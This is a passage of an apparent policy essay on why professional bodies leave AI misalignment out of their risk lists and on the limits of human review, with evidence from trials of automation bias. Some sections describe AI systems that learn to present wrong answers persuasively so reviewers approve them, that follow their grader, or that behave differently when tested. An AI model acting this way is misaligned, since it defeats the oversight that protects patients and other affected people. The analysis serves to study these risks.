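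A lack of evidence cannot fully explain why misalignment is left out, because the same bodies list harms that nobody has counted. The Law Commission of England and Wales discusses gaps in liability that might arise, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns about swarms of coordinating weapons, and military bodies worry about wars that AI might start by accident. Drafters may accept these forecasts because each extends a familiar problem. Armies already know about weapons whose effects spread too far, and lawyers about victims with nobody to sue. Their work has no similar precedent for a machine that has picked up a purpose of its own.

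Most of the current editions of these documents predate July 2026, when Højmark and colleagues published their experiment on a model that learned to follow its grader. If revisions in 2027 and 2028 still leave out misalignment, a lack of evidence will look like a weaker excuse.

### Where members meet AI

Doctors, lawyers and aid workers usually meet an AI system after its developers have finished training it. Misalignment arises during training, so these users see only odd answers, which could have many causes. If this explains why their professional bodies leave misalignment out, bodies closer to development should discuss it more.

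The military evidence fits the idea that people close to training are more likely to notice misalignment. Armed forces commission and test some of their own systems, and the 2025 GC REAIM report, which came from the military community, is the only document from an organisation in the five communities that names misalignment. The labor evidence doesn't fit, because the European Trade Union Confederation discusses the people who label training data but covers only their working conditions. Being close to training gives people a chance to notice misalignment, but somebody still has to suggest what to look for.

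The evidence available to members is also changing. Bloomberg Government reported in February 2026 that lawyers' attention had moved within eighteen months from errors and confidentiality to AI's effects on the profession's core systems, beginning with agentic workflows. A lawyer who asks a chatbot a question sees only its answer, but one who supervises an agent may see a log of its steps. The log can show the system departing from its instructions, as the agents' own text did in the Hugging Face incident. Users of agents will therefore have better evidence of misalignment than users of chatbots had, provided that they read the logs and the logs are accurate.

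### Who caused the harm and who must answer for it

Professional ethics depends on a person being responsible for the work. Describing software as having aims could make it easier for a doctor to blame the software for a missed tumour, so a professional body that wants to prevent such excuses has a reason to avoid that description. If this explains why misalignment is left out, the bodies that insist most firmly on human responsibility should be the least likely to mention it.

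In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield distinguished causal responsibility, which concerns what caused a problem, from political responsibility, which concerns who must do something about it. He called the power to define a public problem for everyone else "ownership" of that problem.

His main example was drinking and driving. *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, a later article about the book, summarises his argument that researchers and officials had turned the problem into a "drama of individualism" whose villain was the "killer drunk". They blamed car accidents on the motorist's moral failings and paid less attention to social institutions and the physical environment. Gusfield argued that people chose this emphasis for political and ethical reasons, and that the known facts did not dictate it. Someone could accept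 that drunk drivers kill people and still ask why a town has a bar that its customers can reach only by car.

Court decisions on invented citations similarly focus on the careless lawyer. Judges are right to punish a lawyer who files a brief without reading the cases in it, but they can do so without asking why the software invented a case. The profession would therefore learn very little about software even from several thousand such decisions.

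The military exception shows that a body can keep firm rules on responsibility and still name misalignment. GC REAIM refused to extend command responsibility to machines, but it also described misaligned systems. In Gusfield's terms, a misaligned weapon can be the cause of an unlawful attack while the commander and the state remain obliged to answer for it. The ICRC comes closer to merging cause and responsibility. It starts from the fact that only people can obey the law and arrives at an account of weapons in which almost the only thing to examine is the users' understanding.

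Labor bodies make a similar choice, but they attribute harms to employers. Tracing a harm to an employer's decision gives a union someone to bargain with, and it often identifies the cause correctly. That attribution is wrong when, for example, scheduling software learns on its own to penalize people who report injuries.

### Problems that members can treat

Professional bodies care about ownership of an issue because their standing depends on it. The American Bar Association (ABA) task force described the association as "uniquely positioned" to assess what AI means for the legal profession, according to ABA Journal's *ABA task force assesses AI's 'opportunities and challenges' in new report*.

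Andrew Abbott's 1988 book *The System of Professions* gives the fullest theory of such claims. According to a review with the same title, he argued that professions compete for jurisdiction over problems they can solve. Psychotherapists took some of their work from the clergy, while lawyers and accountants negotiated how to divide theirs. New technology can weaken a profession's hold on its work or create an area that nobody yet controls. Abbott described professional work in medical terms, as diagnosis, inference and treatment. He thought professions differed from other occupations in using abstract knowledge to "annex new areas".

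His theory suggests that a body will mostly list harms its members can treat, and the documents support this. The World Medical Association pairs each harm with a safeguard that a doctor, hospital, regulator or developer can apply, and the ABA's ethics opinion pairs every risk with something a lawyer can do. Doctors cannot retrain a model, and a risk with no remedy is awkward to include in professional guidance because readers will want to know what to do about it.

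Abbott's theory also suggests that professionals who do take up misalignment will describe it in a way that makes their knowledge useful. For example, Kolt and colleagues turned to law, and Armitage turned to a campaign by health professionals.

Security specialists have done the same. In March 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, published a paper that defines misalignment much as AI safety researchers do and separates it from unreliability. The paper discusses misalignment alongside adversarial compromise, in which an enemy tampers with a model. A compromised model and a misaligned one may behave alike, and many of the same tools help against both. Armed forces already guard against sabotage, so the comparison presents misalignment as something they know how to handle. CNAS sets no occupational standards, so its paper is not evidence of what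 official military lists contain, but it shows how misalignment could enter them.

Abbott's theory fits well, but nearly everybody recommends what they know, so the same pattern might appear even if Abbott were wrong about competition. The military commission named misalignment without offering any treatment for it, which counts against the theory, although it gave the subject only a few lines. According to the review of Abbott's book, the theory has so many variables, with no way to weigh them, that we can use it to predict where professions will compete but not who will win. We therefore can't use it to predict whether lawyers, security specialists or AI researchers will eventually take charge of misalignment.

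### Drafting by consensus

Associations and governments usually start from existing texts. The World Health Organization built its 2024 guidance on principles from 2021, and a committee that has to agree on a text will usually keep the categories its members already share. Bowker and Star found this in the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. Its terms for one group of lymphomas came from a formulation that sought common ground among several rival systems, and some of those systems' terms had no exact equivalent in it. They also observed that established standards are difficult and expensive to change.

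If consensus drafting explains the omission, misalignment should appear in texts that one person or a few people control, and be vague or absent in texts that many parties approve. The general pattern fits this, since outside the military everyone who named misalignment spoke in a personal capacity.

The American Federation of Teachers provides the closest comparison. Its July 2026 resolution and its president's column came nine weeks apart, and only the column mentions misalignment. The union's mandate, members and place in the economy were the same for both, so they cannot explain the difference. New evidence might explain it, because a run of alarming news came between the two. The president's December statement does not mention misalignment, so even a single author who is free to mention it may not.

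Negotiators can also keep a phrase without keeping its meaning. Bowker and Star use the term "boundary object" for something that several communities share and all recognise, but that each can adapt to its own use. "Loss of control" is such a phrase in *Pathways to Action*, the outcome document of the 2026 military AI summit. Diplomats and AI researchers can each interpret it in their own way, so governments could endorse the sentence without settling which meaning they intended.

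The GC REAIM report is the hardest case for this explanation, because many people had a chance to remove the passage on misalignment. The commission took outside comments in February and March 2025, and again in July and August through a "silent procedure", which in diplomacy usually means that a text stands unless somebody objects by a deadline. Foreign and defence ministries submitted comments, as did individuals from the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The commission followed its usual method for an earlier submission to the United Nations. One commissioner, Thompson Chengeta, wrote the first draft, and GC REAIM then added contributions from other commissioners, experts and the secretariat.

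The passage was either kept through those rounds or added during them. Its wording is cautious, and the successive drafts would show whether anyone asked for that caution.

### Whether AI specialists make the difference

A simpler possibility is that documents include misalignment when an AI researcher helps write them. The main exceptions in medicine, law and the military, along with the teachers' union president, provide a rough test of this.

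| Who named misalignment | AI researchers among the authors | What the text was about |
|---|---|---|
| Federspiel and colleagues, 2023 | No | AI as a threat to health and human existence |
| Armitage, 2025 | No | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and public health |
| GC REAIM, 2025 | Yes | Military AI in general |
| Kolt and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Using law to align AI |
| Weingarten, September 2026 | No | AI safety |

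Three of the five covered misalignment without a specialist, and including one does not guarantee coverage. The computer scientist Maura Grossman contributed to the ABA task force's first report, but she wrote about deepfakes. Specialists tend to write about their own area, and most computer scientists do not work on misalignment.

Subject matter is a better explanation. Four of the five texts set out to discuss advanced AI or alignment, and authors who choose that subject will almost inevitably come across misalignment. But institutions can raise the subject without discussing misalignment. The ABA's Year 2 report warns about superhuman AI in its closing pages, and *Pathways to Action*, which is backed by governments, mentions superintelligence, but neither text describes a system with an unintended aim.

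The military commission is the only case where specialists seem to have been decisive. Its members included the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Toby Walsh, Yi Zeng and Balaraman Ravindran, and its report is the only one of the five that covers AI across a whole profession. Russell also helped facilitate one of the commission's workstreams. However, the members of its five-person drafting committee came from law, political science and philosophy.

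Russell also sat on the planning committee of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities for AI safety, alongside Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others. The Singapore text has a section on assessing the risk of losing control, and one of its three main parts covers monitoring AI systems and intervening when they go wrong. The military report covers the same danger only in a short passage and a box. It seems likely that the specialists on the commission got misalignment onto its list, and that the commission's military subject limited the coverage. One case cannot establish this, since other commissioners might have raised misalignment.

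### Two research fields that seldom meet

Drafters who look for outside expertise on AI find two bodies of research. AI ethics covers fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems in use, while AI safety covers robustness, control and the dangers of very capable systems. A committee's list of risks will depend partly on which one it consults.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers don't collaborate much. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped their co-authorships. About 83% of the links joined authors in the same field. The connections between the fields depend on a few people, with 5% of the papers supplying more than 85% of them. When the researchers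 removed the 400 best-connected authors from the map, the share of links within a field rose to about 91%.

The separation is less complete than it appears from these figures. By the same keyword count, 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. This is a loose measure, since a single keyword from the other field was enough to count as mixed, but it is evidence that many researchers know the other field's vocabulary.

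*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 1,775 papers from the two leading AI ethics conferences and 1,780 from safety researchers. A language model scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined ideas from both. The study put 95.4% of the papers in a category it calls disengagement. Of the remaining 163, 72 set the two fields side by side without connecting them, 59 tried to bridge them on a shared problem, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field, for instance by objecting that fears about losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

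Disagreement probably doesn't explain most of the disengaged papers. A paper about detecting corrupted training data, for example, may have no reason to discuss justice. The scores also depend on judgement, and the researchers' own ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's. The figure is better evidence of different work habits than of hostility.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that concerns about algorithmic management at work, the lack of any way to challenge automated decisions, data collection without consent and unequal environmental effects appeared mostly in ethics papers. Concerns about tampering with reward signals, self-improving AI systems and collusion between agents appeared mostly in safety papers. The concerns in the professional lists closely resemble those in the ethics papers. The lists cover consent, appeals, surveillance and bias in detail, but have no heading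 for misalignment or collusion.

The resemblance suggests that professional bodies took much of their list from AI ethics, or from people trained in it, but neither study traced the sources of professional guidance. Doctors' groups and unions may instead list surveillance and bias because their members experience them. Both explanations could be true, since a committee will readily borrow a category that describes what its members already complain about.

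Even the papers that bridge the fields might not lead a professional reader to misalignment as AI safety researchers understand it. The fields meet most often over values. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Those bridging papers typically apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should have. Answering that question does not establish whether a system has adopted the values its makers chose. A reader who came to the subject through ethics would probably use "misalignment" as Devidal did, to mean a conflict with laws and ethical standards.

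### What professionals themselves fear

Professional bodies might leave misalignment out because their members do not worry about it. The available surveys are little help in checking this because they asked about other subjects. The American Medical Association's figures on physicians' fears concern insurers that use AI to refuse treatment, and the humanitarian surveys measured aid workers' use of AI, their training and their employers' policies.

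For lawyers, the closest substitute for a poll is the ABA task force's list. According to Law360, its leading fears and challenges include lost skills, deepfakes and law firms' lack of technical knowledge. The list reflects the views of the task force and its advisers, and the task force's members presumably know more about AI than most of their colleagues.

That lack of knowledge may affect which risks lawyers think of. Someone who does not know how developers train a model has little reason to wonder what goals it learned. Most respondents to the humanitarian survey had also received little or no training in AI. Members may therefore be silent about misalignment only because nobody has explained it to them, and a body that took its priorities from such members would be relying on people who had not heard of the risk.

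A better survey would describe a concrete case. It could ask nurses how worried they would be about software that recorded sick patients as stable because its makers had rewarded it for short queues, and how worried they would be if it made the same error at random. If nurses worried equally about both, their association would have some reason to treat the two alike.

### The case for leaving it out

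One reasonable defence of the omission is the division of labour. Doctors cannot inspect a model's training, but developers, government testers and specialist researchers can. Bengio and colleagues relied on a similar division when they narrowed the scope of their 2026 report. On this view, each body should describe the harms it understands, and readers who want the full picture should consult several lists.

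That division of labour is sensible in principle, but it works only if the groups pass on what they learn. A hospital sees what a system does to patients, and the developer sees how it behaved in training. If the hospital reports a death as drift caused by unfamiliar patients, the developer will look for better data. The two research fields most able to connect these observations, AI ethics and AI safety, barely refer to each other's work. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field.

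Most bodies could also say that they have seen no clear case of misalignment in their own field. ECRI would be right not to rank misalignment as a hospital hazard based on the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, which tested no hospital software.

Part of the reply is that cases go unrecorded when there is no category for them, and the experiment provides some independent evidence that the danger is real. The experiment is also relevant to hospitals and law firms, because they increasingly use products built on general-purpose models, and a tendency a model acquires in training can carry over into a new product. This transfer is uncertain, since later safety training may weaken the tendency. The evidence seems enough to justify a sentence in a professional list, but not a place near the top.

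**Displacing present harms.** Roytburg and Miller call the next objection the "distraction argument". Critics of AI safety hold that concentrating on unlikely, speculative catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised communities, and delays justice for them. A medical association has limited time with legislators, and discussing superintelligence leaves less of it for software that underestimates how ill Black patients are.

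The objection is a strong argument against making AGI a leading theme of clinical guidance, but a much weaker one against mentioning that software may learn to pursue a faulty target. That concern applies to ordinary products now, since patients already have chatbots on their phones that agree with their dangerous plans. Roytburg and Miller do not try to settle whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other. Their data could not show this, because the data cover who works with whom, not where money goes.

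They also describe the opposite complaint, the "scoping argument", that calls for justice or inclusion are too general for an engineer to build into a system. Professional bodies could fairly make the same complaint about AI safety. "Guard against misalignment" is no more useful to a ward manager than "be just" is to a programmer. Any entry on a professional list would have to state something a member can do, such as asking a supplier what it rewarded the system for in training.

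Finally, professional bodies can argue that they do not need to name a cause if their safeguards work against it anyway. A report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025), from a joint project with the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, gives this idea some support. One of its key findings, headed "Different diagnostics, same cure", is that responsible innovation can address the full range of risks. The CNAS paper partly supports it too, since many tools for handling sabotaged models also help with misaligned ones. In a hospital, checking patients' outcomes and letting nurses overrule software would help whatever had gone wrong.

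But SIPRI was concerned with practices in the AI community, whose members can change how they design and train a system. Its report found that the community follows these practices inconsistently. A hospital that has bought a finished product has fewer remedies, and some of them depend on why the system fails. More testing before purchase will expose a system that makes frequent mistakes, but it may miss one that behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

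Drafters who focus on unreliability can cite the finding in *The Hot Mess of AI* about inconsistent errors on hard tasks. CNAS, by contrast, warns that misalignment may worsen as systems become more capable. The disagreement matters to software buyers because a hospital that blames every failure on unreliability will expect the next, more capable version to be safer, and may cut back its checks when it upgrades.

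## Keeping a person in charge: the remedy all five propose

All five communities recommend human final authority, the rule that a qualified person must review what an AI system produces and answer for the result. A hospital that cuts back its checks after an upgrade weakens this safeguard. The table quotes five versions of the rule, from the World Medical Association's statement, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the AFL-CIO's principles and the ICRC's submission to the United Nations.

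| Community | Wording | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | A licensed physician "must review and retain final authority over all AI outputs" | The physician |
| Legal | The right amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task" | The lawyer who files the document |
| Military | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Commanders and operators |
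| Labor | A right to override AI decisions, "especially in safety-sensitive or even life-or-death situations" | The worker, or whoever hears an appeal |
| Humanitarian | "human control and judgement are preserved" in decisions that put life, liberty or dignity at risk | Commanders and detaining authorities |

Physicians must review every AI output before it affects care, while lawyers decide how much checking each task needs. Judges are responsible for the orders they sign, even when software helped draft them. The level of human judgment the Pentagon considers "appropriate" can differ between a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts vehicles.

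The medical rule is the strictest, but the World Medical Association's own preamble contradicts it by saying that AI "may perform independently" in specific, well-defined tasks if people remain accountable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes one such system, which screens diabetic patients for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. In a trial with 900 people, it correctly flagged 87.2% of those who had the disease and cleared 90.7% of those who did not.

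In labor texts, the software often supervises workers, so a right to override it is a right against the employer. The requirement for human control is weakest in aid programmes, since the Red Cross and Red Crescent's 2026 draft resolution omits the earlier outline's point about it. The ICRC is firmer about detention in war, holding that decisions to deprive someone of liberty "can only properly be made by human authorities". For nuclear command, it does not trust human review and wants armed forces to keep AI decision-support systems out entirely.

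### Six steps in a review

For a review to work, the system has to produce an output that the reviewer can examine. The reviewer needs information about the case, time to consider it, the competence to judge it and the power to override the output, and has to answer for the result. Any of these six conditions can fail even if the other five hold.

A reviewer can reject a program's false alarms, but gets no alert to review when the program misses a case. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that a later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognised how poorly it performed, because each of them saw one alert at a time.

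A missing alert can also make people less watchful. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of scans with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

The reviewer needs some evidence that does not come from the system. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026), an independent legal researcher's post on the ICRC's blog, gives the example of an electrical substation that supplies both an army and a city. A decision-support system could estimate how long a blackout would last and which hospitals would lose power, so a commander might foresee harm they would otherwise miss. But the data may leave out improvised repairs or the informal routes by which people reach aid, and the commander would then see a precise forecast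 with no sign of these gaps.

The ICRC wants developers to show users, without overwhelming them, how a system weighs its data and how current the data are. But Sánchez notes that software usually generates explanations after the prediction, using a separate approximation, so a persuasive explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to check.

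Organisations often buy AI to save time, and careful review uses up some of the time saved. At three minutes each, 10,000 reviews take 500 hours, compared with about 83 hours at thirty seconds each. The World Medical Association asks for both thorough review and transparency that adds no paperwork for physicians. The ICRC accepts the delay more openly and advises slowing some decisions down.

**Override.** A nurse has little power to reject an AI recommendation if doing so means filling in a long form or risking a reprimand. The AFL-CIO's ban on retaliation addresses the risk of reprimand. The law can also discourage doctors from disagreeing. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, or for ignoring available information after rejecting correct advice.

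The assumptions about competence and accountability are harder to assess. Several recent trials have studied competence, and accountability is the main argument that defenders of human review give for keeping a reviewer even when the other steps fail.

### When the system knows more than the reviewer

In October 2026 Microsoft published a comparison of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with individual physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%.

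Microsoft's simulation did not include teams of specialists and cannot show whether patients would do better. It compared physicians with the system but did not test how well physicians reviewed the system's answers. Still, a doctor who would diagnose a third of these cases correctly is in a weak position to judge a system that diagnoses four-fifths correctly. Research & Development World describes a similar result with real patients' records, from a study of emergency cases at a Boston hospital in which o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, outperformed two physicians at each stage of care.

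A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still help by catching mistakes the system misses. Someone who knows little medicine, for example, may notice that the system has the wrong patient. But a reviewer with the final say can also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

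Competence can also decline with use of AI. A study by Budzyń and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI detection tool. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

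The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or the time of year might explain part of the decline. Sánchez's search found no other direct evidence of deskilling. The same kind of tool raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial of 685 patients, so a hospital would have good reason to use it. The decline would matter most when the tool was unavailable or wrong, which is when the hospital needs a reviewer.

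### What reviewers do with wrong answers

Researchers have tested automation bias by giving clinicians wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated around 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%. As Sánchez points out, the AI was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of real products, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that AI can mislead experts, but it doesn't show how often this happens in clinics.

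Training did not prevent physicians from being misled by AI errors in a trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and consulting ChatGPT's recommendations was optional. Half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

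People may be just as vulnerable to bad advice from each other. In another experiment, physicians did about equally badly whether researchers attributed the same wrong advice to an AI system or to a human expert. That weakens the idea that automation bias is a particular tendency to defer to machines, but it doesn't make human review any more reliable.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides evidence on the other side. It reports a randomised trial, in real clinics, of a chatbot that patients use before a consultation. A classifier performed close to chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, so the physicians do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. They also saw the patients themselves, which gave them information that did not depend on the chatbot. But the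 comparison does not show whether they would have caught a serious error.

Public evidence about military decision support is much thinner. The ICRC bases its warning about automation bias under stress on an expert consultation, not on measurements in combat. Geairon notes that the military uses and technical details of these tools are largely undocumented in public. The medical studies are therefore only a rough guide, especially since a radiologist can look at the scan again, while a commander may have a few minutes and no other view of the target.

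### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each woman's scans. In AI-supported screening, AI sorted the scans for reading by one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas.

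Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard screening, and the rate of false alarms was the same. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). Radiologists' reading workload fell by about 44%, according to Sánchez.

Several of the assumptions behind review held in this trial, since the AI pointed to a particular area of an image and a trained radiologist could judge it. The trial did not measure how much the radiologists contributed, because no group had its scans read by AI alone. Using AI saved work by removing the second human reader from many scans. The trial supports a careful division of work between people and software, which is a narrower claim than the World Medical Association's rule that a physician must review everything.

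### Ten thousand cases

The benefit of human review depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. Reviewers who catch 70% of the errors stop 140 and let 60 through. If they are rushed and catch only 40%, they still stop 80 but let 120 through.

This calculation assumes that reviewers never override a correct answer. If they override just 1% of the 9,800 correct answers, they add 98 new errors. The careful reviewers would then leave 158 errors, still fewer than the system's original 200. The rushed reviewers would leave 218, so patients would have been safer with no review. Review therefore helps only if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce, and a reviewer who is much less accurate than the system is more likely to override correct answers.

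A second reviewer helps if the two people make independent mistakes. One who catches 70% of the remaining 60 errors would leave 18. But if both reviewers miss those errors for the same reason, for instance because they look exactly like normal results, all 60 remain.

### When a system has learned what reviewers approve

Ordinary mistakes, such as those caused by a failed sensor or an outdated record, occur regardless of what the reviewer will notice. Some are subtle, but many are obvious, so review works reasonably well.

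That changes if developers train a system on reviewers' decisions, rewarding it for answers that reviewers approve. The careful reviewers in the earlier example noticed 140 errors and missed 60. At best, the system learns to avoid all 140, but training doesn't discourage the other 60 because the reviewers approved them, so they still get through.

In a worse case, it corrects 90 of the 140 and learns to present the other 50 in a way that reviewers accept.

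| Situation | Errors the system makes | Errors reviewers catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Careful reviewers | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Rushed reviewers | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Careful reviewers, after the system has learned what they approve | 110 | 0 | 110 |

At the hospital in the last row, the number of errors that reach patients has almost doubled, from 60 to 110, although the reviewers are as careful as ever. The hospital would still see encouraging figures, because the system makes far fewer errors than before and reviewers have stopped rejecting its answers.

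The figures are invented, but systems have already learned to persuade their evaluators in an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, and to follow their grader in one by Højmark and colleagues. Neither experiment measured how often this happens in products that hospitals or armies use. Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding results they have checked independently.

The 60 errors can persist even if the system is not misaligned, because training on approval does not change them. For the 50 convincing errors, the system is misaligned under Shah and colleagues' test if it has information showing that the answers are wrong and presents them persuasively anyway. A buyer could produce a similar effect without any training by choosing the supplier whose product's answers its staff reject least often.

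The World Medical Association wants hospitals to track AI recommendations alongside doctors' final decisions, and Sánchez suggests studying how often clinicians disagree with a system as a possible safety indicator. But in the example, the rate of disagreement falls to zero as the harm grows, so a low rate is reassuring only if other evidence, such as patients' later test results, shows that the approved answers were right.

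Lawyers have an advantage when they check a cited case, because they can consult the court's own records, which the AI system did not write and cannot make more convincing. They have no such record for judging whether a concession in a brief is needless.

### Responsibility as a reason to keep the reviewer

Defenders of human final authority can accept most of this evidence and still want a person to sign off on decisions, because they think review also establishes who must explain, correct and answer for them. Geairon argues that a court can judge an attack only if it can trace how the decision-maker weighed the available information. If a commander has to record that reasoning, investigators can examine it later, even if the review caught no error at the time.

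The same issue is now reaching hospitals. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation without relying on the fact that the system produced it, and to write down their reasons. This is sensible and may also make doctors more careful.

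The argument is a good reason to name a responsible person, but naming one does not make the reviewer better at spotting errors that look right. It can also expose a reviewer who has thirty seconds per case and no independent information to the unfair blame that the European Trade Union Confederation fears.

The World Medical Association insists that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment "must always lie with the physician", but it also wants legal liability to reflect each party's role in design, deployment and use. These positions are compatible if the physician answers for how carefully she reviewed the output and the developer answers for flaws that no careful reviewer could have seen. In the fictional field hospital, a nurse who approved the queue without looking at the patient's blood pressure would share the blame for his death. If the screen had shown her only the word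 "stable" and she had no chance to examine him, most of the blame would belong to the people who built the system and those who decided how she had to use it.

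## From risk category to policy instrument

A hospital can decide how long its nurses have to check software, but it usually cannot make the developer retrain the software or pay compensation for a death. Those require a policy instrument such as a law, a court ruling, a treaty or a contract. A risk category affects which instrument people choose because it usually includes a cause, which suggests who should act. If careless lawyers cause false citations, a court can fine them. If employers monitor staff too closely, legislators can forbid it.

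A match between a body's list of risks and a later law is weak evidence that the list led to the law, since both may respond to the same news. A record that the body sponsored the law or submitted draft wording would be better evidence, as would a phrase the drafters copied from the body. If the law came first, the dates can rule out influence from the list.

| Community | Risk | Instrument | State in early December 2026 | Evidence that the body shaped it |
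|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | Dismissal and monitoring by software | State laws, contract clauses | Four California laws signed | Strong: unions sponsored the bills |
| Medical | Tools that fail or drift | Device approval, product liability | Mostly in force | Mostly resemblance |
| Legal | False citations, unreliable evidence | Sanctions, disclosure orders, evidence rules | Sanctions common, no new federal evidence rule in force | Courts acted first |
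| Military | Unintended attacks | Testing, legal review, declarations | Reviews required in many states, declarations voluntary | Strong: shared wording |
| Humanitarian | Weapons with unforeseeable effects or human targets | Treaty bans | No mandate to negotiate a treaty | Submitted wording, partly reflected in a draft |

### The workplace laws that unions sponsored

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed four bills on AI at work that the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) had sponsored. The Teamsters, a union with many members in trucking and warehouses, co-sponsored three of the four. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that brings a bill to a legislator and campaigns for it, so the unions are directly linked to the text of these bills.

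- **SB 947** bars employers from using AI to discipline or dismiss workers without human oversight and corroborating data.
- **SB 951** gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI, by updating the law on advance notice of mass layoffs.
- **AB 1331** bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.
- **AB 1883** bans AI surveillance that infers workers' emotional states or collects their neural data.

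All four bills address harms in the AFL-CIO's principles, but they did not result from the principles. California's legislature had already passed SB 7, an earlier version of SB 947, when the AFL-CIO published the principles in October 2025. Newsom vetoed SB 7 that month. The principles and the bills came out of the same campaign, which had to try again after the veto.

Contract clauses are quicker, because a union needs only the employer's agreement, but they bind only the employers that sign. The 2026 agreement on synthetic performers between SAG-AFTRA and the studios, for example, protects only people working under that contract, whereas SB 947 applies to workers who have no union.

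These laws also show how closely a policy instrument follows the risk category behind it. In the earlier example, warehouse scheduling software learns to give fewer shifts to workers who report injuries. SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal, and a court might not count fewer shifts as either. If it did, the law's requirement for corroborating data would help, because a manager would need a reason from outside the software for cutting the worker's shifts. But nobody would have to find out why the software had recommended the cut.

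### Medical devices and product liability

Most of the policy instruments that match the World Medical Association's list predate it. In the United States, makers of AI diagnostic devices usually need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. Most get it by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a maker's plan for future changes in advance, so that the company can update a model without a new application each time. The association asked for validation and continuous monitoring in October 2025, so its statement cannot have shaped either rule, though national medical associations may have influenced them.

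Since 2016, American law has exempted some decision-support software from device approval if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The clinician's judgement then takes the place of the regulator's, which is risky if clinicians catch as few wrong answers as the trials of automation bias suggest.

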